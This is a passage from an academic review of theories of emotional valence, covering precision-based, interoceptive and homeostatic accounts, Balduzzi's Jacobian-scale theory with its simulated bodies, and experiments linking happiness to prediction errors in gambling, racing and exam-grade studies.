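The second and fourth rows fit the theory, since she feels bad when the air gets worse and good when it improves. In the third row, the air is as bad as ever but the rate of change is zero, so a steady toothache is a problem for this theory too. Solms and Friston say that the quality of a feeling changes only when the size of the errors changes. They could mean that a steady error leaves the existing bad feeling in place. But then the badness would come from the error, and the change in precision would only mark when the feeling shifts.

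The last column is more worrying. Once ω has settled at 1/*e*², the influence of the error is 1/*e*, so a need that is twice as far from being satisfied has half as much influence. The longer the person stayed in bad air, the less it would drive her to get out. Giving larger errors less influence would be sensible for a faulty thermometer, but it could be fatal for a bodily need. Solms says that signals from inside the body take priority because the organism inherits fixed beliefs about them that nothing can override. This prevents her from revising her settling point, but it doesn't prevent ω from falling, so something other than the equation would have to keep ω up.

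It is also unclear whether gaining confidence in an error signal is good or bad. In the précis, Solms equates losing confidence in a prediction with gaining confidence in the errors it produces, and says that this is bad. But ω in the equation is confidence in an error signal, and a rise in ω is supposed to be good. Intuitively, a suffocating person's alarm grows stronger as the air gets worse, but according to the equation it weakens.

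The best solution probably relies on every signal in the brain having its own precision. The precision of the suffocation signal could then rise while the person's confidence about which way to go falls, and valence could depend on her confidence. Solms and Friston describe something like this when they link dopamine to the precision of beliefs about action, which rises when a cue settles what to do next. But on that reading, the theory comes close to that of Hesp and colleagues, and valence requires a model of possible actions. If valence depends instead on the precision of the bodily signal, the equation needs no such model.

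### Needs, choice and movement

Both papers and the précis require the system to have needs. Solms and Friston say that self-assessment of this kind does not arise in non-living systems, which do not have to minimise free energy to continue existing. This excludes the curve-fitting program, even if someone makes it satisfy the equation by adding a line of code that estimates the precision of its errors. In the précis, Solms restricts sentience to systems that must ask questions about the world "in relation to their existential needs".

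Needs alone, however, give only what Solms and Friston call a proto-mental state. A single-celled organism registers how it is doing, and they are willing to call this affect, but they do not claim that the organism feels as we do. They can also easily imagine an organism or machine whose precisions are set so that all its responses are automatic, and they say that large parts of the human nervous system work this way. Solms (2019) writes that an organism has to feel the value of its states only when it must compare and rank several needs in changing and novel circumstances.

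Strictly, this claim is about when feeling becomes useful, and an animal might have feelings before it had any use for them. But Solms also says that the word "affect" applies to an instinctive response only if the response leaves some uncertainty that requires choice and learning, so he seems to mean that choice is a condition of feeling as well as the reason for it.

It is less clear that a creature must have more than one need to have feelings. The person in the burning building is trying to meet only one need, for air, and is choosing between routes. If her case is representative, one need is enough, provided there are several uncertain ways to meet it. Having several needs would then explain why feelings come in different kinds and compete, but not why there are feelings at all. Solms's general statement in 2019 does require several needs, so his example conflicts with it.

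Neither version requires every feeling to come with movement. Solms follows Freud in treating thinking as virtual action, trying out an option without carrying it out, and he says the main task of the conscious cortex is to delay movement to allow this. A person can therefore lie in bed feeling thirsty while considering whether to get up. According to Solms and Friston, only creatures that can represent themselves can think this way, and representing oneself requires a cortex. They say a creature with only a brainstem would still have feelings but would test its options by carrying them out.

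Solms's verbal account of the theory seems to require that a creature represent its possible actions in some form, but the equations contain no such representation. Solms says that a self-organising system must keep asking, "What will happen to my free energy if I do that?" This question is about expected free energy, and a system cannot ask it without representing the actions it might take. In the equations, M stands for the action the organism is actually taking, which may be a reflex, and there are no terms for policies or their expected outcomes.

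### A simulated animal with two needs

Timmer (2024) tested whether the equation could rank needs in practice in a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Affective Active Inference and Precision Estimation*. The simulated animal, Hydar, is loosely based on *Hydra vulgaris*, a small freshwater animal with a very simple nervous system. Hydar can only move up and down in the water. Its ideal temperature is at the surface and its ideal place for food is two metres down, so it cannot satisfy both needs at once. It has internal sensors for hunger and temperature, and external sensors for food and water temperature.

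In the first experiment, Timmer held the precision of the temperature preference at 3 and steadily raised that of the food preference from 0.3 to 30 to imitate growing hunger. Hydar first moved towards the surface and then, as the food precision rose, down past the halfway point. When Timmer set both precisions to 3, Hydar settled at one metre. Precision can therefore resolve a conflict between needs. But Timmer had to program the increase in hunger by hand, because the equation only estimates precision from incoming errors and cannot impose the precision the animal needs. Timmer suggests that the equation may be better at estimating sensory noise than at enforcing a priority. The last column of the table shows the same weakness.

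In the second experiment, the equation did set the precisions. Hydar started at one metre, with equally strong preferences for food and temperature, and Timmer then added noise to the external temperature sensor. That sensor's precision dropped, and Hydar swam down towards its food. When Timmer moved the noise to the food sensor, Hydar swam back up. Timmer interprets the first move as bad feeling about temperature and good feeling about food, which had become the more pressing need.

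In this experiment, the added noise had a variance of 0.25, but the equation's estimate of the temperature sensor's variance settled at about 1.54. Most of the difference came from the gap between Hydar's actual depth and its estimated depth, which its temperature preference kept pulling towards the surface. The equation responds to the size of an error whatever its source, so a faulty thermometer and an unmet need for the right temperature lower the estimated precision in the same way.

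Timmer claims a proof of concept for ranking needs by precision, but says the model is too simple to count as conscious, or as affective in the way living things are. This seems right, and by Solms's own standards Hydar lacks something important, because it does not compare courses of action. It has competing needs and uncertain senses, but it moves by continuously reducing its present errors, so it has no choices to make in the sense that the person in the burning building does.

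In the précis, Solms says that building an artificial consciousness is possible in principle and would be the ultimate test of any claim to have solved the problem of consciousness. He urges extreme caution because the consequences could be dire. It is hard to see how the test would work. Suppose an engineer built a robot that escaped from smoke-filled rooms by tracking a suffocation signal and changing direction whenever the signal grew. This would show that the mechanism does the job Solms assigns to feeling, but whether the robot felt anything would be as disputable as before.

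### Why the mechanism should feel like anything

The main philosophical objection to the theory comes from David Chalmers, who argues that one can explain everything a mental process does and still not know why experience accompanies it. He calls this the hard problem of consciousness. By this argument, a brain could register its needs, rank them, adjust its precisions and choose a way out of the building without feeling anything. Solms and Friston report that one of their referees made much the same point, saying that a theory defining consciousness by its function cannot solve the hard problem because the problem is aimed mainly at such theories.

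Their first reply is that Chalmers picked the wrong function. It makes sense to ask why vision is ever conscious, because much of it is not. But Solms thinks it is perverse to ask this about the arousal of feeling. In *Mark Solms, Consciousness as Precision Optimization* (Solms, Douglass and colleagues, 2022), a transcript of two online discussions, he makes the same point against theories that treat affect as perception of the inside of the body. If affect were a kind of perception, he says, it would have the same problems as vision.

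Feelings are felt by definition, but the objection is about whether the process Solms describes must be a feeling. Its main ingredient is the precision-weighted difference between predicted and actual bodily signals, which looks very much like perception of the body. Solms and Friston themselves call it interoceptive inference. If the brain can compare predicted and actual blood pressure without feeling anything, it is reasonable to ask why it could not do the same for oxygen.

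Solms's second reply compares consciousness to legs. He grants that some non-conscious mechanism could conceivably have done the same job, but animals can also move without legs, and this doesn't show that we don't have them. Biologists do not have to prove that legs were inevitable, and he thinks it unfair to demand more of an explanation of consciousness.

This answers the question of why evolution did not use a different mechanism, but Chalmers asks why *this* mechanism comes with feeling. He can imagine a creature with exactly the same error signals and precisions as ours but no experience, whereas nobody can imagine a creature with working legs that lacks the ability to walk. Solms and Friston also concede too much when they suggest precision-weighted prediction errors as a possible non-conscious alternative, because their theory uses those same errors to explain feeling.

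Solms has a better reply in his dual-aspect monism. He holds that brain activity and feeling are two appearances of one underlying process, as lightning and thunder are two appearances of an electrical discharge, so the brain does not produce feelings. If the suffocating person's alarm is the adjustment of precision in her brainstem, as she experiences it from the inside, then the mechanism does not have to produce anything more. The analogy is incomplete, because physicists can explain how a discharge makes both light and sound, and nobody can yet explain why adjusting precision should feel like anything. Still, a scientist can reasonably accept such an identity if the evidence in people is good enough, without first ruling out every imaginable creature that has the same mechanism but no feeling.

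However, showing that feeling is identical to a brain process in people would not settle which feature of that process matters. Solms emphasises the choice that feeling serves, but his own analogy suggests that the process can occur without serving a choice. An animal lying on its back can kick its legs without going anywhere. An animal might likewise feel better or worse as its brainstem adjusts precisions, even when it has no choice to make.

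## Valence as the sensing of the body's own condition

Solms and Friston think that feeling begins in the brainstem and that the cortex supplies its objects and detail. A related group of theories also ties feeling to the regulation of the body but gives the cortex a larger role. On these theories, what a person feels depends on how her brain infers the causes of signals from inside her body, which it does to keep her body within safe limits. Proponents call this interoceptive inference. Interoception is the sensing of the body's own state, including its heartbeat, hormones, gut and immune system. The neuroscientist Anil Seth developed one version with several colleagues, and Lisa Feldman Barrett and W. Kyle Simmons developed another.

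### Predictions that regulate the body

In *Active interoceptive inference and the emotional brain*, Seth and Friston (2016) suggest that the brain controls the internal organs in the same way that, according to active inference, it controls movement. To raise an arm, the brain predicts the sensations that a raised arm would produce, and reflexes move the arm until the sensations match. On their account, the brain also predicts a certain level of blood sugar, for example, and this prediction acts as the set point for autonomic reflexes, which control glands, blood vessels and internal organs involuntarily. In another of their examples, an embarrassed person blushes because her brain predicts the bodily signals of blushing, and her blood vessels widen to produce them.

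The same predictions shape what she feels. According to *Preparing the body for psilocybin therapy* (2026), Barrett and Simmons propose that the regions of cortex that send predictions to the body also send them to the insula, where they can become conscious as bodily sensations. Signals from the body then correct any wrong predictions. Hunger at noon may therefore be partly an estimate of how the body feels then. Seth and Friston add that the emotion depends on what the brain takes to be causing the signals. A pounding heart may be part of fear if the brain attributes it to a dog, but not part of any emotion if the brain attributes it to climbing stairs.

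Seth and Friston acknowledged in 2016 that direct evidence for interoceptive predictions and prediction errors was still lacking. *Preparing the body for psilocybin therapy* says that brain imaging has since confirmed the process. Even if it has, that does not explain why some predictions of bodily signals are pleasant. The behavioural findings that Seth and Friston describe don't explain this either. People tend to experience a virtual body as their own when it flashes in time with their heartbeat, but this concerns the sense of self. In a study of people with and without autism, those with a larger gap between how well they thought they sensed their bodies and how well they detected their heartbeats reported more anxiety. Anxiety is closer to valence, but it could cause the gap as easily as result from it.

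### From a set point to a feeling

Interoceptive inference is better at explaining why feelings are bodily than why they are good or bad. The brain may predict a racing heart before both a job interview and a fairground ride, even if the first feels bad and the second feels good. Saying that the brain expects the interview to go badly and the ride to be fun would not explain this difference, because it already assumes that one is bad and the other good.

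The set point is a more promising source of valence. In *Emotion and allostatic control*, Caria and Pezzulo (2026) describe an organism that infers that its temperature is above the preferred level, feels discomfort, and starts to sweat. If the discomfort is the prediction error itself, it should last as long as the error does. A toothache that stayed the same all afternoon would be unpleasant all afternoon, which rate-based theories have trouble explaining.

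But a theory that equates bad feeling with error struggles to explain pleasure. A cold drink on a hot day feels best at the first gulp, when the error is still large. Pleasure seems to depend on the error falling, whereas steady discomfort seems to require only that it be large. A theorist could combine the two, as Van de Cruys in effect did for pain, but would then need a rule for weighing them. In Barrett's theory, as Caria and Pezzulo describe it, valence and arousal derive from bodily signals, and the person's learned concepts then turn them into fear or anger. This explains where valence comes from but gives no formula for it.

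### Does sweating count as an action?

In active inference, sweating is an action, because it changes the body's signals to match a prediction. But a reflex needs only variational free energy, F, and no policies. Caria and Pezzulo apply this distinction to the regulation of emotion. They say sweating needs only F, as do some anticipatory responses, such as cooling the body when a cue signals that heat is coming. Planning by expected free energy, G, is optional. Their example of planning is a runner who isn't thirsty yet but decides to take a bottle of water.

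The overheated organism feels discomfort without planning, so in this example valence requires a generative model and a preferred state, but no policies. However, Caria and Pezzulo also say that affect is intrinsically linked to models that continuously predict the outcomes of future actions and whether these are good or bad for the organism. If that describes all affect, the overheated organism feels no discomfort unless it can also plan.

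Seth and Friston face a similar difficulty. They say that for an action to reduce prediction error, the brain must represent how specific actions would change its sensory signals. But they also explain blushing by a reflex, which doesn't involve comparing alternative actions. In their example of low blood sugar, the body can release stored glucose by reflex, or the brain can turn down the precision of the errors that drive the reflex and lead the person to prepare a meal. They don't say whether the person would feel hungry only in the second case.

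An earlier model by Seth and his colleagues suggests an intermediate position. *The Interaction between Interoceptive and Action States* describes two parallel components, one that sends control signals to the muscles and one that sends them to the autonomic system. Each predicts the result of its own signals and compares the prediction with the feedback. A brain with only the autonomic component would have a model of its own actions in a limited sense, since it would predict what its signals do to the heart. But it would not need to compare possible signals with one another, which affective charge requires.

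People also regulate their feelings by choice. They slow their breathing, reinterpret a bad performance review as useful advice, or concentrate on a neutral detail during a medical procedure. Caria and Pezzulo treat such strategies as policies, and the last two are covert actions.

### Reward as a return to the set point

A neighbouring theory works with set points but does not need the brain to infer the causes of its bodily signals. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, describe the state of a body by a list of quantities such as glucose and temperature. They define drive, D, as a distance between the current state and the set point:

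D = (Σ |*h*ᵢ\* − *h*ᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

Here *h*ᵢ is the current value of a quantity, *h*ᵢ\* is its set point, and *n* and *m* determine how strongly large deviations count. The reward from an outcome is the amount by which it lowers D.

Suppose *n* is 4 and *m* is 2, so that D is the square of the deficit when there is only one need. A meal that reduces a hunger deficit from 10 to 8 then has a reward of 100 − 64 = 36, but the same meal has a reward of only 12 if it reduces the deficit from 4 to 2. If the animal also has a thirst deficit of 10, the first meal's reward falls from 36 to about 23, because thirst now accounts for much of the drive.

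Solms would object to combining all needs into one total. With these exponents, his animal with a fear of 5 and a sleepiness of 9 would gain about 60 by sleeping and about 4 by escaping, so it would go to sleep. Keramati and Gutkin could answer that their agent learns from experience and would take later injuries into account. They could also say that fear isn't a bodily quantity with a set point.

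Keramati and Gutkin prove that an agent that maximises its reward also keeps its body as close as possible to the set point, if it discounts future rewards. Without discounting, the rewards along any path add up to the difference in drive between its start and end, so the agent would have no reason to prefer staying well fed to starving and then feasting. Joffily and Coricelli's valence adds up in the same way. The resemblance is closer still if one treats drive as surprise about the state of the body, as Keramati and Gutkin note one can, because reward is then a fall in that surprise.

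Their simulation of alcohol tolerance shows how hard it is to say what counts as an action. In the original experiment, animals received a daily injection of ethanol after a cue. Their temperature dropped sharply on the first day, but the drop gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the cue came without ethanol and their temperature rose above normal, so they had learned to warm themselves in advance. The simulated agents learn to choose this warming response over doing nothing. Other theorists would describe the same response as a conditioned reflex. Both descriptions fit the temperature readings, so the readings can't show whether the animals had a choice.

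Keramati and Gutkin describe reward, a signal that an agent learns from. An agent could learn from this signal without feeling anything, so their account becomes a theory of valence only if one adds that the signal is felt.

### Responsiveness and the distance from death

*Affective Valence as the Interoceptive Rate of Change of Jacobian Scale* (Balduzzi, 2026) keeps the idea that valence is a rate of change but drops the generative model. Balduzzi objects that earlier theories require the modeller to choose the goal or set point, and he thinks they don't explain why some losses are felt and others aren't. For example, a stroke can destroy a large region of cortex without pain, because brain tissue has no pain receptors. The paper is a single-author preprint from October 2026 and reports no new data from people. There seem to be no published replies yet.

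Balduzzi measures how responsive a system is by how much each of its actions changes when each of its parameters, such as the strength of a connection between two neurons, changes slightly. The table of these responses is called a Jacobian. An "action" here is anything the system emits, from a limb movement to the firing of a neuron. Balduzzi had already argued, in *Differential Functionalism* (2026), that Jacobians shape the structure of experience. His account of valence uses only the Jacobian's scale, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If the entries are 3 and 4, the scale is 5. If exhaustion halves every response, the scale drops to 2.5 and its natural logarithm, written λ, falls by 0.69.

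Four definitions connect this number to the body.

| Term | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal set | All states in which the scale is zero, so λ is minus infinity | Death |
| Essential variable | A quantity that the system's actions affect, that affects the scale, and that can carry the system towards the terminal set | Energy reserve, intact tissue |
| Self-sustaining system | A system with at least one essential variable | An animal, even when asleep or restrained |
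| Internal input | A variable that essential variables affect, that affects the scale, and that does not run down by itself | Activity of pain receptors, a hunger hormone, a forecast of the energy reserve |

Valence is the rate of change of λ that is due to the internal inputs:

*v* = Σ (∂λ/∂*u*)(d*u*/d*t*)

The sum runs over the internal inputs *u*. Each term multiplies how strongly an input affects the log scale by how fast that input is changing. When *v* is positive, the body's own signals are moving the system away from the terminal set, which feels good. Only self-sustaining subjects have valence, and a subject cannot consist of parts that do not interact.

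In Balduzzi's model of a body, a signal of the energy reserve sets a gain, *m*, which multiplies all activity. If the signal is accurate, *m* = E/(E + E₀), where E is the reserve and E₀ is a constant, set to 1 here. When the reserve is 0.5, a meal worth 0.5 raises *m* from 0.33 to 0.50, so λ rises by 0.41. When the reserve is 4, the same meal raises λ by only 0.02. Food is therefore more pleasant to a hungry animal, even though nobody has specified how full the animal should be. Losses also change λ more than equal gains do. At a reserve of 1, gaining 0.5 raises λ by 0.18, while losing 0.5 lowers it by 0.41. Balduzzi offers this as an explanation for why bad experiences affect people more than good ones, though he notes that the saturating formula for *m* was his own choice.

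### The same gain, felt and unfelt

If someone else controls *m* with a dial and turns it down, all the system's responses shrink and λ falls. This fall has no valence, because the dial carries no information about anything the system maintains by its own actions, and so *m* is not an internal input. If *m* instead depends on the system's signal of its own reserve, which the system refills by its activity, the same fall in *m* comes through an internal input, and the system feels it.

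Balduzzi's example of the dial is general anaesthesia, which greatly lowers responsiveness without feeling terrible. This is weak support because an unconscious patient would feel nothing on any theory. The stroke is a better example, because the patient can be awake, with her bodily signals intact, and still feel no pain from the loss. He justifies the distinction by saying that only a signal can be mistaken and can guide action, whereas direct damage weakens a system without informing it.

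An engineer could record *m* in a self-sustaining system over a day of hunger and meals, then use the dial to replay the recording in a second system that receives the same external inputs. The two networks' activity would be identical at every moment, but the distinction implies that only the first would have felt hungry. Balduzzi could accept this odd result, since he holds that valence depends on causal structure. Anyone who thinks that feeling depends only on the activity itself will reject his account on this point.

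### Simulated hunger and injury

To separate the effects of the reserve from those of its signal, Balduzzi simulated ten randomly generated systems, each with a small neural network of 16 hidden units. Low energy slowed their activity directly as well as through the signal. When he stopped the systems' actions from affecting the reserve, it ran down and valence became more and more negative. When he also held the signal at its last value, the reserve ran down just as before, but valence stayed at zero. He then left the actions intact and lowered the signal to half the reserve's level. Valence fell at once, and the lower gain also reduced foraging, which caused an actual energy shortage.

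Balduzzi says that these results follow from the definitions and from choices he made by hand. The results show that the definitions are consistent and separate need from feeling, but cannot show that the definitions are true. Need and feeling do separate in people with long-standing diabetes who lose the warning symptoms of low blood sugar.

The experiment also exposes a problem in the definitions. An essential variable must be one that the system's actions affect. Once Balduzzi has cut the actions off, the reserve no longer qualifies, so strictly the system has no internal inputs and should feel nothing as it starves. Yet he counts the decline as felt. He also says that a restrained animal remains self-sustaining because what matters is what a system can do. A restrained animal could eat if someone released it, and the simulated system could likewise refill its reserve if someone reconnected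 it. How far this reasoning extends determines whether a system that has permanently lost its ability to sustain itself can still suffer.

In another experiment, he injured one of 32 locations in a simulated body. With its receptors working, the body had negative valence, concentrated at the injury. With the receptors off, valence was zero and the body lost more tissue, because its withdrawal reflex no longer responded to the damage.

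Balduzzi then let a body learn how strongly receptor signals should raise or lower its activity. Repairing tissue now used energy from the shared reserve. When learning favoured maintaining the reserve and the tissue, the body learned to guard the injured part and to rest as a whole, and injuries that took more energy to repair hurt more. With the receptors off, this body still felt the injury faintly, as hunger, because repair drained its reserve. These results are more informative than the earlier ones because he did not set the size or direction of the response himself.

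When learning instead favoured a higher λ, once the effect of the receptor signals was included, the body learned to raise its activity everywhere when injured. The injury felt good at first. Then the reserve collapsed, the body lost the tissue, and its total valence fell far below that of the other bodies. Balduzzi calls such a system a wirehead, an agent that drives its own reward signal instead of pursuing what the signal stands for.

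The collapse happens because activity uses energy. If energy were supplied from outside, so that the system no longer had to maintain its reserve, the reserve would stop being an essential variable on Balduzzi's definitions, and the system would no longer feel changes in the reserve's signal. The pleasure available from energy is also limited, because *m* cannot exceed 1. A body that starts with *m* at 0.5 can gain at most 0.69 of pleasure in total, however much it eats.

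### Steady pain again

In Balduzzi's theory, as in Joffily and Coricelli's, a signal that stays constant has no valence. Balduzzi acknowledges that if pain persisted while its signals stayed constant, this would count against his theory. He cites evidence that weak continuous pain fades, while stronger continuous pain grows as the pain pathway becomes more sensitive.

Suppose that the onset of a toothache takes ten seconds and halves the part of responsiveness that depends on bodily signals. For the pain to stay as bad as it was at onset, that part has to keep halving every ten seconds, which leaves about one four-thousandth of it after two minutes. Balduzzi says that unfelt changes can offset the felt ones, so total responsiveness need not fall. In his model, though, tissue and the direct effect of energy cannot rise above their full values, so the network itself would have to become thousands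 of times more responsive. It is hard to believe that this happens in someone with a toothache.

He could instead say that the later pain is far weaker than the pain at onset, but sufferers would disagree. Pleasant drowsiness is also a problem for his view. Someone dozing off in a warm bath is becoming less responsive, apparently because of signals from her body, and she enjoys it.

### Language models, robots and simulated bodies

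Balduzzi concludes that language models have no valence. Cutting their power would move them towards their terminal set, but the power comes from elsewhere, nothing they do affects the supply, and they have no internal input that carries information about it. He adds that they do not feel their training, because people impose its objective on them. One could reply that a language model does affect its power supply indirectly, since companies stop running models that nobody uses. The lack of an internal input is therefore the stronger part of his argument.

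A robot that recharges its own battery also fails the test if it runs at full responsiveness until the battery cuts out. But Balduzzi allows that a robot would be self-sustaining if its responsiveness declined smoothly with its signal of the remaining charge and it had learned to recharge. Even a robot vacuum cleaner that slowed down as its battery emptied and learned the way back to its dock would come close to meeting this condition. Whether it felt anything would then depend on whether it was a subject, and Balduzzi's criterion for that is provisional.

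He also denies that his simulated bodies feel anything. The computer that runs them has an external power supply, and he applies the hypothesis to the system being modelled, not the simulation. Some philosophers would object that the simulated reserve, signal and activity affect one another just as they would in an animal. He would have to reply that valence depends on physical interactions, and that a reserve that is only a number in memory does not keep the computer running.

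His conditions mention actions but do not require the system to represent them. A system's internal inputs can include a forecast of its reserve. In his simulations, valence then drops when a cue signals a coming loss and recovers if the loss does not occur. But the forecast is optional, and it need not compare courses of action. An animal that fed entirely by reflex could have valence, as long as it was a subject and a signal of its reserve affected how responsive it was.

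## Experiments on feeling, prediction and choice

Balduzzi's theory, like most of the others, rests on simulations and everyday examples. Psychologists have long run experiments in which they control what happens to volunteers and what the volunteers expect, and ask them how they feel. Few of these experiments were designed with the theories in mind, so one has to work out what each theory implies about the results.

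### Does faster progress feel better?

In *Velocity Relation*, Hsee and Abelson (1991) proposed that satisfaction depends on how fast an outcome is changing, as well as on its level and its distance from a reference point. They asked people to compare imagined situations, such as a student's class standing rising by the same amount in three weeks or in six. People expected to be more satisfied with the faster rise, and they preferred a small, fast improvement to a larger, slower one. This second preference is hard to reconcile with Joffily and Coricelli's account, in which valence adds up over time to the total fall in free energy (F), so the larger improvement should bring more pleasure overall. But the situations were imagined, and people may be wrong about what would satisfy them.

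Lawrence, Carver and Scheier (2002), in *Velocity Toward Goal Attainment in Immediate Experience as a Determinant of Affect*, measured actual moods. Participants worked on an ambiguous task and received false feedback about their performance. Everyone got the same score in the final block, but some people's scores had risen to it, some had fallen to it, and some had stayed level. Compared with the level group, mood improved in people whose scores had risen and worsened in people whose scores had fallen.

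The score itself cannot explain that difference. Speed of progress can, but so can confidence in one's plans, because an improving score suggests that they are working. Phan and Beck, in *The Impact of Goal Progress Velocity on Affect*, point out that most research on speed concerns goals that people are unsure of reaching. Fast progress toward such goals also makes success seem more likely, so these studies cannot show whether people enjoy the speed or the improved chance of success.

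Research outside the laboratory has the same limitation. In two two-week studies, *Velocity Explains the Links between Personality States and Affect* (2017) examined whether a sense of faster progress towards their goals explains why people feel better when they behave in an extraverted way. The studies measured progress as participants perceived it, and a good mood may itself make progress seem faster.

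### Happiness in a gambling game

A reward prediction error is the reward a person receives minus the reward she expected. It differs from the prediction errors in the earlier sections because it is positive when things go better than expected and negative when they go worse. In *Decision Affect Theory*, Mellers, Schwartz and colleagues (1997) showed in two experiments that unexpected amounts of money affect people's feelings more than expected ones. They also found that an outcome is less pleasant when the alternative that didn't happen was better.

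Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, studied how such reactions build up over time. While lying in a scanner, 26 people made 150 choices between a certain amount of money and a gamble. If they chose the gamble, they learned the outcome six seconds later. After every two or three choices they moved a slider to show how happy they were at that moment. The best model of their ratings was

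Happiness = w₀ + w₁ΣCR + w₂ΣEV + w₃ΣRPE

CR is a certain reward the person chose, EV is the expected value of a gamble she chose, and RPE is the reward prediction error when she learned the gamble's result. The sums run over past trials, and each event's weight is multiplied by γ with every later trial. The average γ was 0.61, so winning a pound five trials ago had about 8 per cent of the effect of winning one now.

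In one trial, participants chose between nothing for certain and a gamble that would either win them 65p or lose them 36p. If the two results are equally likely, the gamble is worth 14.5p on average, so its result will be about 50p better or worse than expected. All three weights in the model were positive, and the weight for the prediction error was larger than the weight for the expected value. The model explained about 47 per cent of the variation in a typical person's ratings.

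Participants started with £20 and finished with an average of £28.51, but they were no happier at the end (54 on a 100-point scale, against 60 at the start). This agrees with theories in which pleasure comes from doing better than expected, since pleasant surprises and disappointments cancel out in the long run.

However, the expected value of a gamble had its own effect on happiness. In a further experiment with 21 people, half of the gambles ended without revealing the result, and people were still happier after choosing a gamble with a higher expected value. Affective charge (Hesp and colleagues' measure of changing confidence in one's plans) does not explain this, since it averages zero over the evidence a person expects. Pattisapu and colleagues' definition of valence as an outcome's utility minus its expected utility could explain it better if the offer of a gamble counts as an outcome,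 because a good offer may be better than the offers the person has come to expect. On that view, good offers should stop pleasing people who always receive them.

Rutledge and colleagues also ran the game as a phone app, in which 18,420 unpaid players gave more than 200,000 ratings. All three weights were positive in each of 92 groups of 200 players. *Testing a computational model of subjective well-being*, a preregistered replication by Vanhasbroeck and colleagues (2021), mostly confirmed the original results. More recently, *Dissociable roles of reward prediction error in the contrasting mood dynamics* added a term for gradual drift in happiness, fitted the model to four datasets, and again found that prediction errors outweighed expected values.

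These results are evidence against a simple version of Joffily and Coricelli's theory, in which an unlikely win should feel worse than a likely one. To explain them, the theory would have to give the people in this game a higher level at which they expect to win, as it does for the slot-machine agent. Van de Cruys's theory needs the same addition, as it did for the two tax letters.

Affective charge has a different problem, which is that it can be the same whether a person wins or loses a gamble. Suppose that a gamble has a G (expected free energy, lower being better) of 1, a certain reward has a G of 2, and the person has no habits and a precision of 1. She initially gives the gamble a probability of 0.73. After she has gambled, either result shows that she is following the gambling policy, so if the two results are equally likely, each raises that policy's probability by the same amount.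 With an F of 0.69 for the gamble and 4 for the certain reward, the probability rises to 0.99 and the charge is +0.26. The formula uses preferences to score plans in advance, not to evaluate the result.

A loss gave Rutledge and colleagues' participants little reason to doubt their judgement, because they could see what was at stake in each gamble and had nothing to learn from its result. A defender could say that losses make people doubt their judgement, which is plausible for someone choosing shares or racehorses. The participants may have felt such doubt anyway, but nobody asked them about it.

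The brain scans are harder to interpret. Activity in the ventral striatum, a deep brain region that receives dopamine, rose with expected values and prediction errors, and it predicted later happiness ratings. While people considered how happy they were, their happiness correlated instead with activity in the right anterior insula, which other studies link to awareness of the body. This fits the interoceptive theories, which hold that feelings depend on how the brain interprets bodily signals. The correlation does not show that the insula produces the feeling. A test of whether activity in the striatum mediated the effect of past events on happiness was not significant.

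### Learning feels different from earning

In the gambling game, an unexpected win was both good news and a prediction error. Blain and Rutledge (2020), in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, separated the two. They had 75 people choose repeatedly between two racing cars. Each car displayed the points it would award if it won, and these points varied randomly from race to race. Participants had to learn from the results which car was more likely to win. In the stable task the better car won 80 per cent of the time, and in the volatile task the better car changed every 20 races.

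A probability prediction error is the result of a race (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) minus the estimated probability of winning. It leaves out the size of the prize. The table compares it with the reward prediction error for two wins with invented prizes.

| Win | Estimated probability | Prize | Probability prediction error | Reward prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely, small | 0.4 | 20 | 0.6 | 12 |
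| Likely, large | 0.8 | 90 | 0.2 | 18 |

Blain and Rutledge found that the probability prediction error explained happiness considerably better than the reward prediction error in both tasks, so the first win should feel better than the second. The reward prediction error predicts the opposite. People did care about the prizes, since they considered both prize and probability when choosing a car. But they could learn nothing about the cars from the size of the prize, and it had little influence on their happiness.

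This is the strongest experimental evidence that happiness has to do with how well a person's model of the world is working, and not only with reward. But only errors in the direction of winning were pleasant, so error-based theories of this kind still have to explain why an unexpected loss feels bad when it teaches as much as an unexpected win.

It is also unclear how an unlikely win should affect a person's confidence in her plans. The win shows that the chosen car was a better choice than she had thought, which should encourage her to choose it again. But it also shows that her estimate was too low, which is a reason to trust her estimates less. Blain and Rutledge's models do not include affective charge or any other measure of confidence in one's estimates, so the experiment cannot show which of these effects matters more for happiness.

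Results from the volatile task are consistent with Joffily and Coricelli's claim that bad feeling makes people learn faster. People's learning rate rose from 0.16 in the stable task to 0.47 in the volatile one, and their average happiness dropped from 55.0 to 49.5. But the experimenters had told participants which task they were doing, which gave them another reason to learn faster. Participants also chose less accurately in the volatile task, which could have made them less happy. The influence of past races on choices faded faster in the volatile task, but their influence on happiness did not.

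*A link between age, affect, and predictions?* says that successful prediction goes with positive feeling in perceptual experiments, whereas a positive prediction error does in gambling games. It attributes the difference to the external reward in gambling, where an error can mean a better outcome than predicted. People may therefore enjoy both making sense of things and doing better than expected, and perhaps no single quantity explains both.

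Conflicting results from versions of one perceptual task bear on whether valence is a forecast of progress, as Fernández Velasco and Loev hold, or a departure from that forecast, as Van de Cruys holds. An earlier study found that people felt better when they expected a trial to be easy and when it was easy, but not when it was easier than expected. Expecting an easy trial is close to forecasting fast error reduction, so this fits the forecast theory. The preprint *Reward Prediction Errors, Not Expectations Or Outcomes, Drive Emotional Valence* modified the task and its analysis to include prediction errors relative to a whole block of trials as well as to a single trial. It found that prediction errors affected feelings, while expectations and outcomes had a negligible influence of their own. This favours the departure theory, but the conclusion depends on how the analysis defines errors,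 since a trial that was expected to be easy may still be easier than the block as a whole and so count as an error.

### An exam grade and the next eight hours

Winning or losing a few pence in a laboratory hardly matters, so psychologists at the University of Miami, led by William Villano and Aaron Heller, studied exam results instead. They asked 249 undergraduates to predict their grades shortly after each midterm exam. Once the students saw their actual grades, they answered short questions about their feelings every 45 minutes for about eight hours. *The highs and lows of expectation in the real world* (2020) reports that their feelings depended more on how the grade compared with their expectations than on the grade itself.

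The researchers developed their model on 93 of the students and tested it on the other 156. For positive feelings, the weight on the gap between actual and predicted grade was 3.1, while the weight on the grade itself was 0.2 and not reliably different from zero. For negative feelings, the weights were −2.7 and −0.7, so a poor grade made students feel somewhat worse even if they had expected it. The effect of an unexpected grade on positive feelings halved in a little over six hours, and its effect on negative feelings halved in more than eight.

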